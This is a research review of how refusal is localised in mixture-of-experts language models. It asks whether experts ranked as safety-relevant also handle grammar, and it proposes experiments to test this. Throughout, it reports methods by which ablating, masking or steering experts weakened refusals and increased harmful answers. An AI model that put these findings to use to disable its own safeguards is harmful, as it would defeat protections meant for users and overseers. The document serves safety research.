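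Their results also suggest that part of refusal lies outside the experts. Intervening on a layer's whole residual stream changed refusals more than intervening on the experts in that layer. On average, the best single expert in the layer reproduced 54% of the effect, and all the selected experts together reproduced 61%. When the expert could come from any layer, a single one reproduced 78%. Expert interventions restricted to the same layer reproduced 76% of the effect when the model had no safety instructions, but only 46% when it was instructed to refuse harmful requests. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries the influence of such instructions, though they did not test attention separately. If so, ranking experts by any statistic would miss that part of refusal.

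## Do experts ranked as safety-relevant also carry grammar?

An expert that helps a model refuse might also help it form sentences, in which case removing it would damage both abilities. The most direct hint of such an overlap comes from a grammar test, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced the test, which has 10,657 English sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles. A model must classify each sentence as acceptable, like "They can sing", or unacceptable, like "many evidence was provided". Linguists write such examples to illustrate one rule at a time, so an unacceptable sentence usually contains a single error. When five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, their majority verdict matched the official label 87% of the time, so a score near 87% is about as good as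 a person's.

Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026) found in *RouteHijack* that acting on experts ranked by a safety contrast alone cut the average CoLA score of seven models from 71.0% to 41.6%. When they excluded widely used experts, the average was 68.6%. They conclude that the unfiltered ranking included "high-frequency polysemantic syntactic experts". The scores alone don't establish that the models lost some of their grammar or that the experts responsible also contribute to refusal, and both must be true for the conclusion to be right.

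### Did the models lose their grammar?

About 70.5% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a model that always answered "unacceptable" would score 29.5%. Random guessing would score 50%. Five of the seven models ended between 31% and 39%, which is worse than guessing and close to the score for always answering "unacceptable". The table also gives scores on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

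| Model | CoLA, unmodified | CoLA, safety contrast alone | CoLA, widely used experts excluded | RTE, unmodified | RTE, safety contrast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 86.5 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 74.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 86.3 | 31.5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 86.8 | 38.5 | 83.5 | 85.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 83.8 | 36.5 | 74.8 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 33.3 | 31.2 | 32.0 | 80.1 | 57.4 |
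| Hunyuan-A13B | 66.0 | 31.5 | 61.5 | 89.9 | 80.9 |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 54.6 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 84.1 | 76.4 |

If a model's answers have nothing to do with the sentences, and it answers "acceptable" a fraction p of the time, its expected score is

0.705p + 0.295(1 − p) = 0.295 + 0.41p.

This formula gives Phi-3.5-MoE's score of 31.5% for a model that answers "acceptable" only 5% of the time, and Mixtral's 38.5% for one that does so 22% of the time. These models may have lost the ability to distinguish acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, or they may have kept it and become much too strict. For example, if a model correctly rejects all 295 unacceptable sentences in a set of 1,000 but accepts only 150 of the 705 acceptable ones, it scores 44.5%.

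DeepSeekMoE 16B scored only 33.3% when asked to judge grammar, before any intervention, yet it could do well on RTE, which requires understanding sentences. Judging grammar on request is evidently a different ability from using it.

The RTE scores are also evidence against a general loss of grammar. Qwen1.5-MoE lost 47 points on CoLA but gained almost two on RTE. RTE tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, which depends on how the words in each fit together, so a model that could no longer process grammar should have done worse. Across all seven models, the average score fell by 10.1 points on RTE and by 1.9 to 7.0 points on three tests of common sense, general knowledge and science. Xu and colleagues also describe fragmented text and endless runs of punctuation, which would be a real loss of language, but any severe disturbance can make a model incoherent, so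 this doesn't show that the experts specialised in syntax.

Warstadt and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which handles lopsided answers better than accuracy does. It runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 when answers are unrelated to the labels, however many of those answers are "acceptable". The overly strict model above would get 0.27, while a model that accepted 150 sentences at random would get about 0. The students' majority verdict got 0.71. Recalculating the seven models' results this way would show how much of the fall came from a change in how readily they answer "acceptable".

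### One expert with two functions, or two kinds of expert?

Even if the models did lose some grammar, Xu and colleagues' result could not show what any single expert does, because they compared two ways of choosing a set of experts and did not ablate experts one at a time. Imagine ten experts whose joint ablation lowers a refusal rate by 20 percentage points and a grammar score by 20 points. If the effects add up, each expert might account for 2 points of both drops. Or five of them might account for 4 points of refusal each, and the other five for 4 points of grammar each. The totals are the same in both cases, but only the first involves polysemantic experts.

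A list of safety-relevant experts could easily include grammar experts, because two bodies of text that differ in safety nearly always differ in grammar too. Refusals often contain "I", "can't" and "sorry", while instructions contain many commands and numbered steps. An expert that handles first-person pronouns would therefore look safety-associated in a comparison of the two. As with the prepositions in legal text, a slight change in style can also move a frequently activated grammar expert above a rarely activated specialist in the ranking.

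General disruption is a possible explanation that would not require any grammar experts. Widely used experts process more tokens, so intervening on them disrupts more of the model's work, whatever they compute. Masking members of the "standing committee" similarly caused a large drop in exam scores, but this does not establish what those experts do. Disruption can also weaken refusal, as Potraghloo and colleagues found when they ran fewer experts without choosing them for any link to safety.

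But general damage doesn't always make a model less safe. Potraghloo and colleagues also tested the official compressed version of Qwen1.5-MoE, which stores the parameters at lower precision. It lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its rate of harmful answers was 8.5 percentage points lower than the original model's. Conversely, Siddiky and colleagues saw refusals fall without any incoherent responses. Refusal and fluency can change separately, so general damage alone isn't enough to explain a fall in both.

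The recovery to 68.6% doesn't show which of these accounts is correct. Excluding widely used experts again treats activation frequency as a measure of importance, this time for grammar. Suppose expert X processes 30% of tokens and contributes to both refusal and grammar, while expert Y processes 2% and contributes only to refusal. The filter drops X from the list and keeps Y. Intervening on the remaining experts leaves grammar intact, so refusal and grammar look separable even though X contributes to both. The filter would produce the same recovery if X handled only grammar, or if X had no special function and just processed a lot of text.

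The filter can also miss experts that matter for grammar but are rarely active, such as one that handles "whom". Even with widely used experts excluded, Qwen1.5-MoE lost nine points on CoLA. Excluding experts by their measured effect on grammar would be more direct. Knowing how much each list affected refusal would also help, because if the widely used experts served both refusal and grammar, excluding them should have weakened the effect on refusal as well as protecting grammar.

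Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained highly ranked experts to make models safer. Training more of the ranked experts improved safety at first, but beyond a certain point the models lost general ability and refused more harmless requests. This would happen if the relevant experts were near the top of the ranking and general-purpose ones were further down, but it would also happen if higher and lower experts did not differ in this way, because retraining more of a model risks more side effects.

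### What a safety ranking picks up

Rankings of safety-relevant experts probably contain more experts for particular topics than experts for grammar. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of safety and topic. They used two measures of how much routing changed between two texts. The first was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the routers' weights for the two texts, averaged over tokens and layers. The second was the number of experts the two texts shared among the top eight in each layer, ranked by total routing weight over each whole text.

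| Texts compared | Divergence | Experts shared, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests with and without an instruction to refuse | 0.010 | 7.04 |
| Translation requests with and without an instruction to refuse | 0.035 | 7.68 |
| Coding and translation requests, both with the instruction | 0.338 | 2.93 |
| Harmful requests and matched harmless ones | 0.101 | – |
| Random pairs of harmful requests | 0.236 | – |
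| Random pairs of harmless requests | 0.228 | – |

Adding an instruction to refuse barely changed which experts the model used, while switching from coding to translation replaced most of the top eight. Some of this difference would appear even if routers ignored topic, because they respond to individual words, and switching tasks changes most of the words in the request while adding the instruction changes none of them. The researchers also measured routing on the request, before the model had written a refusal, so an expert that becomes active only when the refusal begins would not appear in these figures.

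The matched requests come closer to isolating harmful intent. In one pair, a plan to break into a government database became a plan to protect one. Changing the intent produced less than half the divergence of a random pair, but the divergence was still well above zero. However, not all seven listed pairs match closely. One replaces deceiving an employer with getting a good job, which also changes the topic. The effect of intent alone may therefore be smaller than 0.101, and seven pairs are too few to measure it precisely.

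Zhang and colleagues also compared routing on a refusal with routing on a compliant answer to the same harmful request. As a control, they compared routing on refusals of different requests.

| Model | Shared experts: refusal and compliance, same request | Shared experts: refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 |

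Refusing and complying used nearly the same experts. In Qwen3, though, refusals of different requests also used nearly the same experts, which suggests that a few frequently activated experts dominate the top eight whatever the text. Qwen3's divergence was only 0.014 between refusing and complying with the same request, but 0.349 between refusals of different requests. The size of this gap is surprising. Refusals of different requests often share their opening words, while a refusal and a compliant answer don't, so one would expect at least some of the difference to run the other way.

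Averages like these can also hide a brief but important change. A 20-token text involves 960 routing decisions in a 48-layer model. If one layer's router chose entirely different experts for a single token, the average divergence would rise by only about 0.001, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Refusal can depend on a change that brief, since most of the answers that turned harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE when expert use was reduced already differed at the first generated token.

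Topic therefore strongly influences expert use, but these comparisons don't rule out a few safety-relevant experts. They also suggest that comparing matched requests would give cleaner rankings. Matched requests share a topic and sentence structure, so experts for drug names or prepositions should be about equally active on both and largely cancel out. If acting on experts ranked this way still damaged grammar, differences in topic and style would be a much less likely cause.

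### Expert choice or hidden state

A model can refuse without choosing different experts. Every selected expert also receives the router-blind part of the hidden state, so an expert that processes both a pharmacist's question and a poisoner's can add a vector that favours refusal for only one of them. It would activate equally often on both, so its contrastive score would be zero even though refusal might depend on it.

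Potraghloo and colleagues found evidence that refusal depends on the hidden state even when the intervention removes experts. They calculated a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average states on harmful and harmless requests. Running fewer experts moved the state at the end of the prompt along this direction, towards the harmless side. Restoring the state's original position along this direction alone, with the experts still missing, reversed 97% of the resulting rise in harmful answers in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. These figures cover only the part of the rise that came from computing the first generated token. Restoring random directions did not have this effect. Removing experts thus seems to have weakened refusal mainly by changing one feature of the state, which many different experts could disturb.

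Marbut and colleagues asked how much of this direction comes from individual experts. They calculated the corresponding direction for each expert's output and measured how much of the whole layer's effect interventions based on a single expert reproduced. The average within one layer was 54%, but a single expert reproduced only 1% of the effect in Mixtral with detailed safety instructions and all of it in OLMoE with brief ones.

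Routing was again a poor guide. For each model and set of instructions, the researchers found the expert in the chosen layer whose direction was most similar to the layer's own, then ranked all the model's experts by the difference in activation frequency between harmful and harmless requests. The most similar experts ranked between 56th and 288th of 768 in gpt-oss-20b, and between 134th and 269th of 1,024 in OLMoE. In Mixtral, one ranked first, but the others ranked 17th and 155th of 256.

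Marbut and colleagues calculated every expert's output for every token, including tokens that the router would have sent to other experts. The study therefore shows what information an expert's output can contain, but not what the expert normally contributes. An expert whose input already contains information about harm may pass some of it on, even if refusal has never depended on that expert.

Without intervention, gpt-oss-20b refused every harmful request. After interventions based on one expert in the chosen layer, it refused 3%, answered 38%, and did neither for the other 59%. Responses that did neither included incoherent text, stray fragments of reasoning and evasions. They made up 35% of the total in Mixtral and only 3% in OLMoE. Recording only refusals would have hidden this damage and made the fall from 100% to 3% look like a specific effect on safety.

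Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated recognising harm from producing a refusal in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that selects six of 128 experts per layer and also has a shared expert. They translated 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, into five Indian languages. In the middle layers, the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests was almost the same in English as in the other languages (average cosine 0.90). The change in the model's state between complying and refusing was nearly at right angles to this direction (cosine no larger than 0.10 in any layer) and was greatest in the last layers. The model therefore seems to recognise harm in much the same way in every language and to turn that recognition into a refusal in a separate, later step.

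To find the components behind this later step, they used gradients to estimate how much each one raises the score of refusal words. In the last layer, the experts together contributed +9.5 and the attention step −8.9, so the two nearly cancelled. In a similar analysis of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a late expert layer contributed +10.2 and an attention step −10.2.

In Sarvam-30B, the last layer's shared expert was one of the main contributors to refusal. Contrastive rankings could not find it because its activation frequency is 100% on both harmful and harmless requests. This expert may also serve both safety and general language. When Kompella and Mahajan tripled its output to strengthen refusal, perplexity rose 24-fold and the model produced no additional refusals. They attribute the collapse to hidden states unlike any the model met in training. Amplifying almost any large component could produce such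 states, so the experiment shows that the model's fluency is sensitive to this expert, but not that the expert handles grammar.

They also ranked the experts in each layer by how strongly their use correlated with harmfulness, and compared the top ten in English with the top ten in each Indian language. The overlap (Jaccard similarity) was 0.43 in a middle layer, which corresponds to sharing six of the ten experts. In the last layer it was 0.03, close to the 0.04 expected by chance. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that each language has its own experts for producing a refusal once the model has recognised harm, which could explain why the model is less safe in some languages.

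The overlap would also be at chance level if harmfulness had no effect on routing in the last layer. Ten experts will always rank highest, even when the correlations are noise, but there would then be no reason for the same ten to appear in every language. The researchers found that experts associated with particular categories of harm still overlapped at 0.117 in that layer, almost three times the chance level. Late routing thus appears to reflect the type of harmful request more consistently than whether a request is harmful, which fits the influence of topic that Zhang and colleagues found.

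### A test of single experts

To find out whether one expert serves both refusal and grammar, researchers would need to ablate experts individually and measure both abilities each time. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) shows why measuring one ability is not enough. The study ranked neurons by their importance for a domain and removed the top tenth in every layer. Removing the neurons for code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models, while a pruning method that removed the same number of neurons lowered them by less than five points. But the researchers tested each altered model only on tasks from the matching domain, so a programming score near zero could mean that the model had lost its knowledge of code or that it could no longer write anything sensible.

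The grammar test should use text unrelated to the harmful requests. Otherwise a model that answers instead of refusing will also change the kind of sentences on which researchers judge its grammar. Minimal pairs, which differ in one grammatical detail, are more suitable than CoLA's yes-or-no questions. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and the unacceptable "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?". The researcher doesn't ask the model for a verdict but compares the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

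m = log P(acceptable) − log P(unacceptable).

Suppose the two log-probabilities are −20 and −26, so that m is 6. If an ablation changes them to −24 and −30, both sentences become much less likely, but m is still 6. If it changes them to −24 and −25 instead, m falls to 1 and the model has lost most of its preference for the grammatical version. The measure therefore distinguishes general damage from damage to grammar, and it doesn't depend on how readily the model answers "unacceptable".

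When testing refusal, researchers should count refusals, real answers and everything else separately, as Marbut and colleagues did. They should also test several languages. Ablating an expert that helps write "cannot" might reduce English refusals only because the model has trouble with their usual wording. The expert would then have one grammatical function that refusals happen to need, rather than two unrelated functions. If ablating it also made the model more willing to help with harmful requests in Hindi, the expert would be more likely to contribute to refusal itself.

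Each tested expert needs several matched experts from the same layer for comparison. Ideally, ablating them would raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. Otherwise an expert with an unusually large general effect would lower refusal and grammar together and be mistaken for one with two functions. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect on refusal, beyond matched experts | Effect on minimal pairs, beyond matched experts |
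|---|---|---|
| One expert has two functions | Falls | Falls when the same expert is ablated |
| The list mixes two kinds of expert | Falls for some experts | Falls for other experts |
| General disruption | None | None |
| The model only became biased on CoLA | May fall | None, even where the CoLA score falls |
| The expert handles a topic | Falls mainly on requests about that topic | None |

Another useful control comes from *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026). The study looked for the experts behind individual facts, then compared ablating the experts found for each question with ablating random experts and experts found for other questions. Experts found for other questions did only 2–3% more damage than random ones, which suggests that the method rarely selected general-purpose experts. A similar control here would rank experts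 by a contrast unrelated to safety, such as legal text against recipes. If ablating those experts damaged grammar as much as ablating the safety-ranked ones, the damage would probably come from how contrastive rankings work, not from a connection between safety and grammar.

The effects of single experts may be very small. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight selected experts from an OLMoE layer, the median rise in loss stayed below 0.02 nats in every layer they tested. Athmaram and colleagues came closest to the proposed design by removing single experts, but they studied religion and clock times instead of refusal and grammar. On the 42 religion prompts where the comparison expert had a similar output norm, removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religious words by only 0.09 percentage points more than removing the comparison expert did, with a confidence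 interval from 0.43 points more to 0.24 points less.

A refusal test would therefore need many requests. Suppose ablating an expert turns 3% of all responses from refusals into answers and 1% from answers into refusals. Researchers would need about 800 requests per expert to have an 80% chance of detecting this net fall of two percentage points at the usual 5% significance threshold. If they tested 100 experts that had no effect, about five would still pass that threshold by chance, so they would have to retest the experts that passed, using new requests.

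Finding that ablating an expert has no effect would not settle the question either, because another expert may take over when one is missing. Researchers could test for this by ablating the expert and its replacement separately and together. If only the joint ablation damaged refusal and grammar, the two experts would be backups for each other in both functions.
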